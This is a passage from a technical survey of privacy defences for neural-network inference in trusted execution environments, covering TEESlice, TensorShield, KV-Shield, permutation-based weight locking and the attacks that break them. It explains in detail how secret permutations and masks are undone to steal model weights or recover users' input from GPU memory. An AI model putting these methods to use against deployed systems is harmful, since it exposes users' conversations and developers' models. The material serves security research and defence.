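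In their 2024 extension, Li and colleagues use these LoRA layers as the private slices. The importance factors were hard to train in such large models, so they rank each slice by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. They remove the slices with the smallest sums, retrain, and repeat, with the same 1% tolerance.

Masking is harder. In an attention layer, the model multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the user's input. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are a query and a key, and $r_q$ and $r_k$ are their masks, the GPU would compute

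$$(x_q + r_q)(x_k + r_k) = x_q x_k + x_q r_k + r_q x_k + r_q r_k$$

To get the first term, the TEE has to subtract the other three. It can compute only the last one in advance, and each of the two middle terms takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid.

Li and colleagues therefore replace some attention layers with a simpler kind, linear attention, that multiplies the queries and keys by fixed weights instead of by each other. The TEE can mask these layers in the usual way, but they are less accurate. During training, the model blends the two kinds:

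$$\text{output} = \beta \times \text{ordinary attention} + (1 - \beta) \times \text{linear attention}$$

The loss function penalises large values of $\beta$, which pushes each layer towards the linear version. After training, the developer replaces the layers where $\beta$ is small. Any ordinary attention that remains, and the part of the KV cache it reads, would have to stay in the TEE to be hidden. The earlier figures for LLaMA2-7B show that this cache can fill a small TEE within a few dozen tokens.

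The evidence for language models is thin. The paper's section on "large language models" reports tests on vision transformers, which use attention to classify images. The slices averaged 0.089% of the arithmetic, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. But the 0.089% covers only the LoRA layers, not attention or masking, and Li and colleagues did not measure speed for these models.

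The TEESlice experiments also covered BART, a language model, on three text-classification tasks. A stolen copy of the model was 55.5% accurate when TEESlice protected the original, 56.1% with full shielding and 81.5% with no protection. The researchers did not run a membership attack because, they argued, the split leaks no additional membership information. None of these experiments covered an assistant that writes long replies.

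Later work has tried to protect LoRA layers with less overhead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *AegisGuard* that keeping all of them in the TEE causes excessive communication delays. Their system adds noise during training to find the LoRA layers that would help a thief most, shields those and sends the others to the GPU. This made inference two to three times as fast as in earlier designs and cut the TEE's memory use to a quarter, while a thief's copy remained no better than under full shielding. But the LoRA layers on the GPU have trained on private data, whereas TEESlice's exposed weights were harmless because they had not. AegisGuard's security results concern theft and do not show how much the exposed layers reveal about membership.

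### Selecting what to hide after training

TensorShield, the 2025 design by Sun and colleagues, starts from a finished model instead. It hides the weight tensors that matter most to the model's decisions and differ most from the public version. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this rule excluded five tensors that an older measure of importance would have selected. Three served much the same function in the public model, and the other two ranked highly on the older measure only because they were large.

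The developer has to simulate theft repeatedly to decide how many tensors to hide. Each attempt takes about 100 passes over the data if the thief's copy is trained to completion. Sun and colleagues instead compare how fast the copy's loss falls in the first few passes with how fast it falls under full shielding. This reduced the average to 10.9 passes.

A separate rule decides which activations to mask. For each set of activations, the developer compares the distribution for members, $P$, with the distribution for non-members, $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

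$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution differs from another. The resulting score is 0 if members and non-members look identical and 1 if they never overlap. An activation that is high for 80% of members and 20% of non-members scores 0.28, while one that is high for 60% and 40% scores 0.03. Sun and colleagues found that activations scoring below 0.1 typically made no difference to their membership attack, so TensorShield can leave them unmasked. It masks the highest-scoring activations until the attack is at most about one percentage point more accurate than under full shielding.

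With these rules, the attack did no better on average than against a fully shielded model. However, the score measures members as a group, so it can miss a few who are badly exposed. Suppose 1% of members produce an activation that no non-member does. The score would be 0.005, far below the threshold, yet an attacker could identify all of those members with certainty. Carlini and colleagues found the same problem with average attack accuracy.

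TensorShield's advantage is its speed on phone-like hardware. The table gives times for ResNet18 on the HiKey 960 board. GroupCover, an earlier design, runs all the linear layers on the GPU in disguised form and masks all the activations.

| Data | TensorShield | Of which masking | Whole model in TEE | GroupCover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.124 s | none | 0.299 s | 0.926 s |
| STL10 | 0.628 s | 0.228 s | 1.368 s | 1.083 s |
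| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 s | 0.364 s | 3.821 s | Ran out of memory |

For small images, masking everything and using the GPU took three times as long as running the whole model in the TEE. A phone's GPU is not much faster than its CPU on small jobs, so it may save less time than the masking adds. TensorShield measures the speed of both processors beforehand and puts each hidden tensor wherever it will run faster, either in the TEE or in disguised form on the GPU. When a tensor runs on the GPU, security also depends on the disguise.

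These timings suggest that TEESlice may be slow on a phone, because it masks every activation it sends to the GPU and its published speeds come from a desktop PC. It might still be faster than full shielding on a phone, particularly for large images, but neither group has compared the two. Sun and colleagues left TEESlice out of their tests because it requires control over training, while TensorShield works with a model trained in any way.

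### What counts as safe to expose?

Zhang and colleagues let a weight leave the TEE only if it was never trained on private data, so no attack, however good, would find anything private in TEESlice's exposed backbone. Sun and colleagues let a weight leave if exposing it did not noticeably help the attacks they simulated. TensorShield's exposed weights still contain traces of the training set, so a better attack could extract more from them.

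The published membership inference results can't settle this question, because both designs score about 50% against the same kind of surrogate attack. The argument for TEESlice depends on how the developer trained the exposed weights, which can be established without attacking them.

TEESlice and TensorShield also differ in which activations they mask. TEESlice masks all of them, which protects the user's photograph as well as the training data. TensorShield masks only those that distinguish members of the training data from non-members. On CIFAR-100 it masked none, which leaves the user's photograph open to reconstruction.

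A developer who is about to train a skin-cancer classifier would get stronger protection from TEESlice than from TensorShield, if the phone has enough secure memory and enough time to prepare the masks. A developer with a finished model would have to train a replacement to use TEESlice, and may prefer TensorShield's weaker protection to none.

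## How does scrambling activations with a secret permutation work?

The TEE chooses a secret random order, and the GPU works on numbers arranged in that order. This permutation doesn't change the dot products that attention relies on, so it leaves no extra terms for the TEE to remove. One-time masks suit attention badly because they do leave such terms whenever the GPU multiplies a masked query by a masked key.

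### Reordering both sides of a dot product

To compare a query with a key, attention multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. With the query (1, 2, 3) and the key (4, 1, 0), the score is

$$1 \times 4 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 = 6$$

Moving the last entry of each list to the front gives (3, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 1), and the score is still

$$3 \times 0 + 1 \times 4 + 2 \times 1 = 6$$

The three products are the same, added in a different order. Reordering only the key would change the score to 11.

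A permutation matrix $P$ describes the reordering. It has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. For the example above,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a list by $P$ puts it in the new order, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ puts it back. $PP^\top$ is therefore the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and

$$(qP)(kP)^\top = q\,PP^\top k^\top = qk^\top$$

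A permutation, unlike a one-time mask, can also be undone after ReLU or any other function that acts on each entry separately. ReLU turns (-2, 5, 1) into (0, 5, 1), and reordering the entries before or after ReLU gives the same result.

### One token in KV-Shield

Yang and colleagues built KV-Shield on this algebra. They assume the attacker is a malicious program that exploits a flaw such as LeftoverLocals to read the GPU's fast local memory, but cannot read the GPU's main memory, where the model's inputs and outputs are. They aim to protect the user's conversation but not the model's weights.

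KV-Shield works as follows:

1. When the language model starts, the TEE reorders the columns of the query, key and value weights in every layer, replacing each grid $W$ with $WP$. It keeps $P$ secret.
2. For each new token, the GPU multiplies the layer's input by these weights, which gives a reordered query, key and value.
3. The GPU adds the reordered key and value to the KV cache.
4. The GPU compares the reordered query with all the cached keys. The scores are correct because $P$ cancels out.
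5. The GPU uses the scores to mix the cached values. The result is correct but in the secret order.
6. The TEE restores the original order, and the layer continues.

Suppose the cache holds the values (8, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 8), and the scores give them weights of 75% and 25%. The correct mix is (6, 1, 5). The GPU stores the values in permuted order, as (4, 8, 0) and (8, 0, 4), so it gets (5, 6, 1), which the TEE reorders to (6, 1, 5).

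For each token, the TEE handles only one short list of numbers per layer. For LLaMA2-7B, this list has 4,096 numbers and takes up 16 KiB, which fits easily even in a small TEE.

KV-Shield scrambles only the queries, keys, values and the mix in step 5. The layer's input is still unscrambled when the GPU multiplies it by the weights, so a program that read this input from local memory could use the attacks on hidden states described earlier. The original LeftoverLocals demonstration read the input to the model's last layer, which KV-Shield does not scramble either.

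Yang and colleagues show with equations that the output stays correct and argue that an attacker without $P$ could not rebuild the conversation. They did not test any attacks or report results from a language model running with KV-Shield.

### Keeping the heads separate

The equations treat attention as a single dot product over the whole list. Real models divide the list into heads, and each head calculates its own scores. LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads of 128 numbers each.

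Suppose a model has two attention heads that each use two numbers, with the query (1, 2 | 3, 1) and the key (2, 1 | 1, 0). The first head's score is 4 and the second's is 3. Swapping the middle two entries of both lists gives (1, 3 | 2, 1) and (2, 1 | 1, 0), with scores of 5 and 2. The total is still 7, but each head's attention weight for a token depends on that head's own score, so both heads' weights would now be wrong.

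A random reordering of all 4,096 numbers would almost certainly move entries between heads in this way. To keep the output correct, the TEE has to reorder entries within each head or move whole heads. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of malware hidden in the order of a model's weights, proves that moving whole heads leaves attention unchanged as long as the matching output weights move too.

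In many newer models, several query heads share one key head, which further restricts the permutation. Qwen2-7B has 28 query heads but only four key heads, so its queries have 3,584 numbers and its keys have 512. KV-Shield's equations use one square matrix $P$ for both, but a single square matrix cannot fit both sizes. The TEE would need a separate order for each key head and would have to apply it to all seven query heads that share it. *RACE* (2026), a method for shrinking queries and keys, follows the same rule when it chooses which entries to keep.

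These restrictions are easy to meet, and they leave plenty of secrecy. A head of 128 numbers has about $10^{215}$ possible orders.

### Rotary position encoding

A plain dot product does not depend on where the two tokens are in the text, so models have to add that information. LLaMA, Qwen and many others use rotary position encoding. The model splits each head's query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the usual speed of rotation for pair $f$ in a head of $d$ numbers as

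$$\theta_f = 10{,}000^{-2f/d} \text{ radians per token}$$

where $f$ starts at 0. The first pair turns quickly and the last very slowly. The score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

KV-Shield reorders the weights, so the scrambling happens before the rotation. The GPU then rotates each pair of numbers at a speed set by the pair's place in the head, regardless of which numbers the permutation put there. In a head of four numbers, the first pair turns by 1 radian per token and the second by 0.01. Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0 | 0, 0), and their tokens are three places apart. Without the permutation, the first pair turns by 3 radians over that distance, almost half a circle, so the score is $\cos 3 = -0.99$, a strong mismatch. If the permutation swaps the two pairs, the same numbers turn by only 0.03 radians, and the score is $\cos 0.03 = 1.00$, a strong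 match.

Swapping the two numbers within a pair also fails, because it reverses the direction of rotation.

For the scores to stay correct at every distance, scrambling and then rotating must give the same result as rotating and then scrambling. Luo and colleagues worked out which matrices have this property. Each pair can mix only with itself, through a block of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} t & -u \\ u & t \end{pmatrix}$$

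which rotates and stretches the pair. A permutation matrix contains only zeros and ones, so $u$ must be 0 and $t$ must be 1. The only permutation within a head that works is therefore the one that moves nothing.

Luo and colleagues conclude that KV-Shield is incompatible with models that use rotary encoding, such as LLaMA and Qwen, although Yang and colleagues had used models from both families as examples. The conclusion is correct for shuffling within a head, but shuffling whole heads still works because the rotation takes place inside each head. LLaMA2-7B's 32 heads can be ordered in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways. Qwen2-7B's four key heads can be ordered in only 24, so an attacker could try them all.

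Values are not rotated, so the TEE could still shuffle them freely within each head, using a different permutation than for the keys. This would not help much, because the collision attack on the KV cache can work from the keys alone.

Another solution is to move whole pairs and keep each pair's original speed. *RACE* does something similar when it removes pairs to save memory. The scores would be exact, but the GPU would need a reordered table of speeds. The original table is public, so anyone who could read the new one could work out how the pairs had moved. This solution would also mean changing the model's code, which Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid. The designer would have to know which numbers form a pair, because, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains, some software pairs neighbouring entries and some pairs each entry in the first half of a head with one in the second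 half.

Some models rotate only part of each head. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers*, some of Gemma 4's layers rotate only the first quarter of the pairs. In those layers, the rotation would not prevent a TEE from shuffling the other three quarters. But the remaining layers, which use a sliding window of recent text, rotate every pair.

A designer can also replace the permutation with a transformation that fits rotary encoding. For example, rotating each pair of coordinates by a secret angle has the property that Luo and colleagues identified. More generally, *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) shows that matching block-by-block changes to the query and key weights can disguise a copied model without changing its attention scores.

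Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, combine secret rotations of pairs with shuffles of whole heads and limited shuffles of nearby pairs, and add noise to the weights. Shuffling nearby pairs is only approximately correct, because neighbouring pairs in a 128-number head differ in rotation speed by about 13%. On a model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 0% to 3.5%. Their system protects text that a customer sends to a cloud server, and they did not test it on phones.

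### How long does KV-Shield take?

Yang and colleagues timed the two permutation steps in an emulated TEE with 16 MB of memory, running on a laptop processor. The times below are for a single layer.

| Numbers per token | Example | Permuting the weights, once | Restoring one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 | 15.75 s | 0.9 s |
| 3,584 | Qwen2-7B | 71.44 s | 3.7 s |
| 4,096 | LLaMA2-7B | 84.22 s | 4.3 s |

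The paper says that preparing a model with more than 20 layers can take 5 minutes, which it calls unacceptable. This figure fits only the smallest size in the table. With 4,096 numbers per token, 20 layers would take 28 minutes, and LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers would take 45 minutes.

Restoring the results is a bigger problem, because it happens in every layer for every token. At 4.3 seconds per layer, LLaMA2-7B would need more than two minutes for each token, or almost four hours for a 100-token reply. Yang and colleagues say the delay is too long for live text generation.

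These times probably reflect the test program more than the method. A grid of weights with 4,096 rows and columns has 28 times as many entries as one with 768, but permuting it took only 5.3 times as long. At all three sizes, the times were about 20 milliseconds per row of weights and 1 millisecond per number in the result. That suggests a large fixed overhead on each pass through a loop, and Yang and colleagues say they used loops because loops were easy to write. Reordering 4,096 numbers should take a processor a tiny fraction of a second.

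A designer could also remove the step that restores each result. The next operation in the layer multiplies the result by the output weights $W_o$. If the TEE replaces these with $P^\top W_o$ at the start, the permutation cancels out by itself:

$$(aP)(P^\top W_o) = aW_o$$

Luo and colleagues use this method in their own defence, KV-Cloak. With it, the TEE doesn't have to reorder anything for each token. The GPU would hold one more set of permuted weights, but it already holds three under KV-Shield.

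### Other things to permute

Researchers have also used secret permutations for other purposes. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) and *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) permute a language model's weights so that a thief cannot use a copy. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) does the same for image classifiers and adds masks and decoys. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (Lee and Kim, 2026) shuffles the features of medical images before a hospital sends them to a cloud server.

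| Design | What it hides | From whom | Effect on accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Shield | Order of the numbers in cached keys and values | A program reading GPU memory | Not measured | 0.9 to 4.3 s per layer to restore each result |
| TransLinkGuard | Order of the rows in the weights | The phone's owner | At most 0.02 points | Under 0.1% extra arithmetic; no timings |
| CoreGuard | Order of the rows in the weights of later layers | The phone's owner | At most 0.02 points in 15 of 16 tests, 0.5 in the other | Five transfers to or from the TEE; no timings |
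| MirageNet | Convolution weights and activations | The device's owner | None | 29% fewer images per second than a TEE-and-GPU baseline |
| Keyed Nonlinear Transform | The patient's identity | A cloud server | Classification AUC down from 0.759 to 0.749 | 0.15 ms per image on a desktop CPU |

### Permuted weights that need permuted input

KV-Shield reorders the columns of the weights, which scrambles the order of the outputs. TransLinkGuard reorders the rows, so the weights work only if the input arrives in the same secret order. For example, with the input (2, 5) and the weights (3, 4), the correct output is 26. TransLinkGuard stores the weights as (4, 3), so a thief who copies them and feeds in (2, 5) gets 23. The TEE sends the input as (5, 2), and the GPU gets 26.

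Saini and colleagues compare such schemes to a lock and key. The locked weights are stored in the normal world, where anyone can copy them, and the TEE holds the permutation needed to use them.

TransLinkGuard gives every layer a different permutation, so the TEE has to reorder the activations between layers. The TEE adds a one-time mask to the activations and shuffles them before the last multiplication in the layer. The GPU does the multiplication, and the TEE then removes the mask and puts the result in the order that the next layer needs.

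Li, Xie and colleagues tested TransLinkGuard against an attacker who copied the locked weights and retrained them on up to 1% of the original training data. The attacker's model was on average 1.01 times as accurate as one built without access to the weights, compared with 2.50 times when the weights were unprotected. They counted the extra arithmetic inside the TEE but did not measure running time.

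CoreGuard reduces the number of trips to the TEE by using one permutation for many layers. It reorders both the rows and the columns of their weights, so each layer accepts input in the secret order and passes output to the next layer in the same order. The normalisation steps between the multiplications still work, because an average is the same in any order. The TEE therefore scrambles the activations only once, halfway through the model. Li, Luo and colleagues chose the midpoint because a thief could replace a missing step at either end by retraining a single layer.

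To process a 128-token prompt with LLaMA3-8B, TransLinkGuard needs 155 transfers and moves about 636 MB, while CoreGuard needs five and moves about 20 MB. At the 1 GB per second that Li, Luo and colleagues give for TrustZone, the transfers would take about 0.6 seconds for TransLinkGuard and 0.02 seconds for CoreGuard. Later tokens would need much less because of the KV cache. The researchers ran their experiments on server GPUs and did not time CoreGuard on a phone.

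They also assumed a stronger thief, with a complete training set for the stolen model's intended task. The stolen model was 1.17 times as accurate as one built without the weights, compared with 9.58 times when there was no protection.

Neither design has KV-Shield's problems with heads and rotary encoding, because the permutation cancels out when the GPU multiplies the input by the query, key and value weights. The queries, keys and values therefore come out in their ordinary order. But the KV cache is then unscrambled too, so a program that can read it learns as much about the conversation as it would without the defence. Neither group tested membership inference, so the results do not show whether permuted weights protect the people in the training data.

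### Shuffled channels in an image classifier

A convolutional layer can sum its input channels in any order, so MirageNet's method, ConvShatter, can shuffle the channels and the matching weights without changing the output. It also shuffles the order of the kernels, splits each kernel into a private part and a mixture of shared ones, and adds decoy kernels. The GPU runs all of these kernels on masked activations. The TEE then discards the decoys' results, combines the rest and restores the order.

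Scrambling left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places for four networks on three data sets. The speed results cover only AlexNet, which processed 5,860 CIFAR-10 images per second, compared with 7,975 for the baseline. Phones are far slower than this, so these results are little help in estimating the delay a user would notice.

Zheng and colleagues report that a thief's copy built using the scrambled weights was only 0.56 times as accurate as one built without any access to the weights. But a thief could ignore the scrambled weights if they made the copy worse, so the fair figure is 1.00, which means the weights were no help.

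The published masking procedure needs clarification. During preparation, it calculates the correction for one mask and stores it. During inference, it picks a new mask for each image but still subtracts the stored correction. This gives the right answer only if the mask never changes, which would make the procedure unsafe. The paper is also unfinished, as its abstract still contains a note to fill in a number.

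### Shuffled features from a medical image

In the Keyed Nonlinear Transform, a hospital runs most of an image classifier itself and gets a 7-by-7 grid of features, with 512 numbers at each of the 49 positions. It uses a secret key to shuffle the positions, then passes the numbers at each position through two layers of random weights generated from the same key. It sends the result to a cloud server, which classifies it.

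Lee and Kim wanted to stop the server from recognising that two chest X-rays come from the same patient. They measured recognition by AUC, which here is the probability that two images of the same patient look more alike to the server than two images of different patients. The transform reduced the AUC from 0.635 to 0.586, where 0.5 is chance. At the X-rays' full resolution, the transform made no difference, but the server could barely recognise patients at that resolution even without protection.

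How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. Shuffling positions does not affect a classifier that averages over all of them, so the small loss of classification accuracy comes from the random layers. Outlining a skin lesion requires the original positions, so whoever draws the outline needs the key to restore them. The overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.754 to 0.710 with the key and to 0.542 without it.

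Keeping the key secret contributed little to these results. With random layers generated from a publicly known key, the AUC was 0.590, almost the same as with a secret one. Secrecy matters more if the server tries to reverse the transform, because an attacker with the key could recover features good enough to pick out the right patient 99.8% of the time, taking about 15 seconds per image.

Lee and Kim also report that shuffling alone lowered the AUC from 0.635 to 0.624, which is hard to explain. The server compares images by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of their features divided by the lengths of the two lists. If the hospital shuffles every image with the same key, the dot product and the lengths stay the same, as in the example with three numbers. The server can therefore still compare scrambled X-rays, for the same reason that a GPU can compute correct attention scores from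 scrambled keys. The small drop may come from random variation in the test.

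## Can a secret permutation be undone, and what resists better?

A permutation reorders a vector's numbers without changing them, so an attacker can recognise a scrambled vector by its contents without working out the secret order.

### What a permutation leaves unchanged

Suppose a malicious program reads four scrambled activations from a phone's GPU. The attacker has a copy of the model and runs two candidate tokens through it, "cat" and "dog". Sorting each list from smallest to largest shows which one the user typed:

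| Vector | Original order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | (2.0, 0.3, 0.7, -1.2) | (-1.2, 0.3, 0.7, 2.0) |
| "cat" | (0.7, -1.2, 0.3, 2.0) | (-1.2, 0.3, 0.7, 2.0) |
| "dog" | (0.5, -0.9, 1.1, 1.8) | (-0.9, 0.5, 1.1, 1.8) |

The match also reveals the permutation, because each value occurs only once. For example, the 0.7 moved from first place to third. If the TEE reuses the same permutation, the attacker can undo it for every later token.

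Shuffling also preserves the sum of the entries (1.8 for "cat") and the vector's length (2.45). When two vectors are shuffled in the same way, their dot product stays the same, which KV-Shield relies on, and so does the distance between them. This can help even an attacker who has no copy of the model. For example, in the first layer of a model with rotary encoding, a token produces the same value vector wherever it appears, so a repeated word leaves identical scrambled entries in the cache.

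The number of possible orders is therefore a poor measure of security. *PermLLM* (2024) describes a system for private inference between a user and a model provider, with more than $2^{117}$ possible orders for its attention scores. Its designers say that the system shows the permuted values to the user, not to the provider. They acknowledge that an attacker could in theory try every possible input until the values matched, but say this would take exponential computing power. In most language models, however, an attacker can avoid this exhaustive search by testing one token at a time, as in the attacks on unscrambled hidden states, and sorting each result before comparing it.

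*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) attacked PermLLM and two related systems, STIP and Centaur. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the attack recovered users' input tokens from all three. These systems protect text that a user sends to a remote service, so the result does not come from a test on a phone.

### Does this break KV-Shield?

Luo and colleagues argue that KV-Shield's secret permutation can be defeated. Shuffling preserves the statistical distribution of the cached values, which leaves them open to the collision attack. KV-Shield also applies the same order to every input, so an attacker who can submit known text can learn the order from the result. On a phone, that attacker could be an app that sends prompts to the built-in assistant and reads leftover GPU memory. Luo and colleagues reached this conclusion by analysis and did not attack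 a cache protected by KV-Shield.

If the model is open, Belikov and Fedotov point to a shorter route. The attacker downloads the original weights $W$, finds the permuted copy $WP$ on the GPU, and compares their columns:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 5 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad WP = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of $WP$ is the third column of $W$, and the other two are just as easy to match. In LLaMA2-7B each column has 4,096 numbers, so two columns are very unlikely to be identical by chance.

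KV-Shield's threat model excludes this attacker, because the permuted weights are in the GPU's main memory, which Yang and colleagues assumed attackers could not access. The weights may still leak in practice, because a GPU copies pieces of them into local memory to multiply them, and LeftoverLocals exposed some such pieces. An attacker might match leaked pieces of permuted weights against the public weights, though Belikov and Fedotov did not try this.

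### Matching weights that fine-tuning has changed

Fine-tuning a public model changes its columns slightly, so an exact comparison fails. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that an approximate comparison is enough. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ArrowMatch, the attack from *Game of Arrows*, works.

Fine-tuning usually leaves each column of weights pointing in nearly the same direction as before. Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, -3), and fine-tuning changes the first to (3.1, 3.9). The defence doubles this column to (6.2, 7.8) and moves it to a secret position. Its cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is above 0.999 with (3, 4) and only 0.03 with (4, -3), so the attacker can match it to the first column. The ArrowMatch attack then uses labels from the phone's model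 to estimate the columns' lengths. Wang, Dong and colleagues found this weakness in five widely used defences.

They also proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which turns every column away from its original direction before shuffling:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

Here $w_i$ is a private column, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers chosen for that column, and $v$ is a secret vector that all the columns share. Because they share $v$, the TEE has to multiply the input by only one extra vector to correct the GPU's answer. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did almost no better than an attacker who sees no weights.

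The scheme is weak because it adds multiples of the same vector $v$ to every column. Suppose $v$ points along the third coordinate, so that the columns (3, 4, 0) and (4, -3, 0) become (3, 4, 20) and (4, -3, 50). Neither resembles its original, but dropping the third number restores both. Liu and colleagues find the shared direction with a standard matrix calculation, remove it, and match what remains to the public model. Across six combinations of model and task, they placed 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly. Their rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs, and the attack needed no queries to the phone's model.

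Using more shared vectors weakens the attack but requires more computation. With 512 of them, Liu and colleagues still placed 99.98% of the columns of BERT-base, a small language model, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing. For one of BERT-base's many layers with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, correcting for 512 vectors takes $512 \times (768 + 768)$, or about 786,000, multiplications per token. The layer itself takes about 590,000, so the TEE would do less work by computing the layer directly.

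Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several published obfuscation methods combine the same four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, altering a few scattered entries, and adding a mask built from a few shared vectors. All four leave some of the columns' original directions visible. Their attack, Collapse, produced accurate copies of models protected by these methods, including ArrowCloak.

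Many of these defences change their secrets every few rounds, but this helps Collapse because the private weights stay the same, so each change exposes another disguised version of them. Each mask hides the weights only along a few directions, and a version with a different mask reveals what the last one hid. Zhou and colleagues also propose two new operations that mix rows and columns. With these added, an attacker's copy was on average no better than one made without access to the weights. They tested the new operations only against the existing version of Collapse and do not claim general security.

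### Masks from a small stored set

TransLinkGuard hides its permutation with one-time masks, but fresh masks are slow to prepare. A common shortcut is to store a few masks, often ten, along with their effects on the layer's output, and combine them in random proportions. Saini and colleagues attacked a version of TransLinkGuard that uses this shortcut, and they argue that any fast implementation would need it.

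Suppose the TEE stores a single mask, (1, 2, 3). The attacker sends it activations of zero, and it returns (4, 8, 12), which is four times the mask. The attacker then knows that every mask is a multiple of (1, 2, 3). Next the attacker sends (1, 0, 0), and the TEE shuffles it, adds seven times the mask and returns (7, 14, 22). A multiple of (1, 2, 3) that begins 7, 14 would end in 21, so the TEE must have moved the 1 to third place. Repeating this for each entry reveals the whole permutation.

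With ten stored masks, the attack always failed when the attacker had fewer than ten samples of pure mask and always succeeded with ten or more. For LLaMA-3 8B, it took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers at that rate. The recovered model scored 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE. Storing more masks, or using a random selection each time, slowed the attack but did not stop it. Saini and colleagues simulated the protocol on a server, not a phone.

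The same weakness affected SOTER's check for tampering. SOTER mixes test inputs with known answers into the data it sends to the GPU, and it builds these tests from ten stored inputs. An attacker who learns to recognise the tests can answer them correctly and return false results for everything else.

### Shuffled answers from an encrypted service

Kim and Lee studied a different arrangement, in which a company's server keeps the model and a customer sends encrypted inputs. The server computes one layer at a time on the encrypted data and shuffles the results, and the customer decrypts them. The shuffle is meant to stop the customer from learning the weights.

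Suppose a layer has two inputs, three outputs and the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The customer sends (1, 0), which picks out the first column, and gets back 3, 4 and 0 in some order. Sending (0, 1) returns 1, 2 and 5, also in some order. If the server keeps one order for the whole session, the answers might be (4, 0, 3) and (2, 5, 1). Values in the same position then come from the same row, so the customer has all the weights and lacks only the original row order. If the server picks a new order for each query, the customer still learns which values each column contains, but not which values share a row.

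A layer with $d$ inputs needs $d$ such queries, plus one query of all zeros to find the biases. Kim and Lee proved that these $d + 1$ queries always recover the sorted values, however the server shuffles. Encryption adds noise to the answers, but the noise has to be small enough for the customer to decrypt them correctly, so rounding removes it.

On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the attack recovered the sorted columns of all 21 layers without error in 5,712 queries, whether the order was fixed or changed with every query. The sorted values were enough to tell 20 separately trained copies of the network apart. Adding 100 times the permitted noise did not prevent this, while adding 1,000 times did but reduced the network's accuracy from 82.2% to 59.0%.

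This attacker is a customer of a cloud service, but the same algebra would work for a phone's owner who could choose a layer's input and read the shuffled output.

### When does a fresh secret help?

When a defence applies a fixed secret to many inputs, the attacker can collect observations until the secret is known. This is a common explanation for these failures, but it accounts for only some of them.

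| Attack | What it recovers | Attacker | Evidence | Would a fresh secret each time stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting permuted activations | User's input | Anyone who has the model and can read the activations | *Hidden No More* recovered inputs from permuted states in three remote systems | No |
| Learning KV-Shield's order from known text | User's input | An app that can read GPU memory | Analysis by Luo and colleagues | Yes, but sorting would still work |
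| Matching disguised weights | Weights | The device's owner | Experiments by Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues | No, and it can help the attacker |
| Filtering out reused masks | Weights | The device's owner | Simulation by Saini and colleagues | Yes, if each mask is entirely new |
| Querying shuffled layers | Values in each column of weights | A cloud customer | Proof and experiments by Kim and Lee | Only partly |

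The attacks that recover weights matter to the people in the training data because they restore the phone owner's white-box access.

Generating entirely new masks takes much more time and memory than using stored ones. In tests by Saini and colleagues on an SGX server, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with stored ones. Across their tests, fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower. Each layer also needed about 224 MB of protected memory to calculate fresh masks, compared with 0.7 MB for ten stored masks. A long conversation would soon use up any masks prepared in advance.

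KV-Cloak and GELO look for something cheaper. Both protect the user's conversation, not the model, and both renew part of their secret often.

### KV-Cloak: a new shuffle for every block

Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak for cloud services that run a model in protected hardware but store its KV cache in ordinary memory. It divides the cache into blocks of 16, 32 or 64 tokens. For each attention head, the keys of one block form a grid $K$, with one row per token. KV-Cloak stores

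$$K' = S\hat{P}(K + A)M$$

The secret mask $A$ changes every key. The permutation $\hat{P}$ then shuffles the rows, so a row's position in the block no longer shows which token came first. $S$ blends the rows together, and $M$ blends the numbers within each row. $\hat{P}$ is new for every block, while $S$, $M$ and $A$ stay the same. The values go through a similar process.

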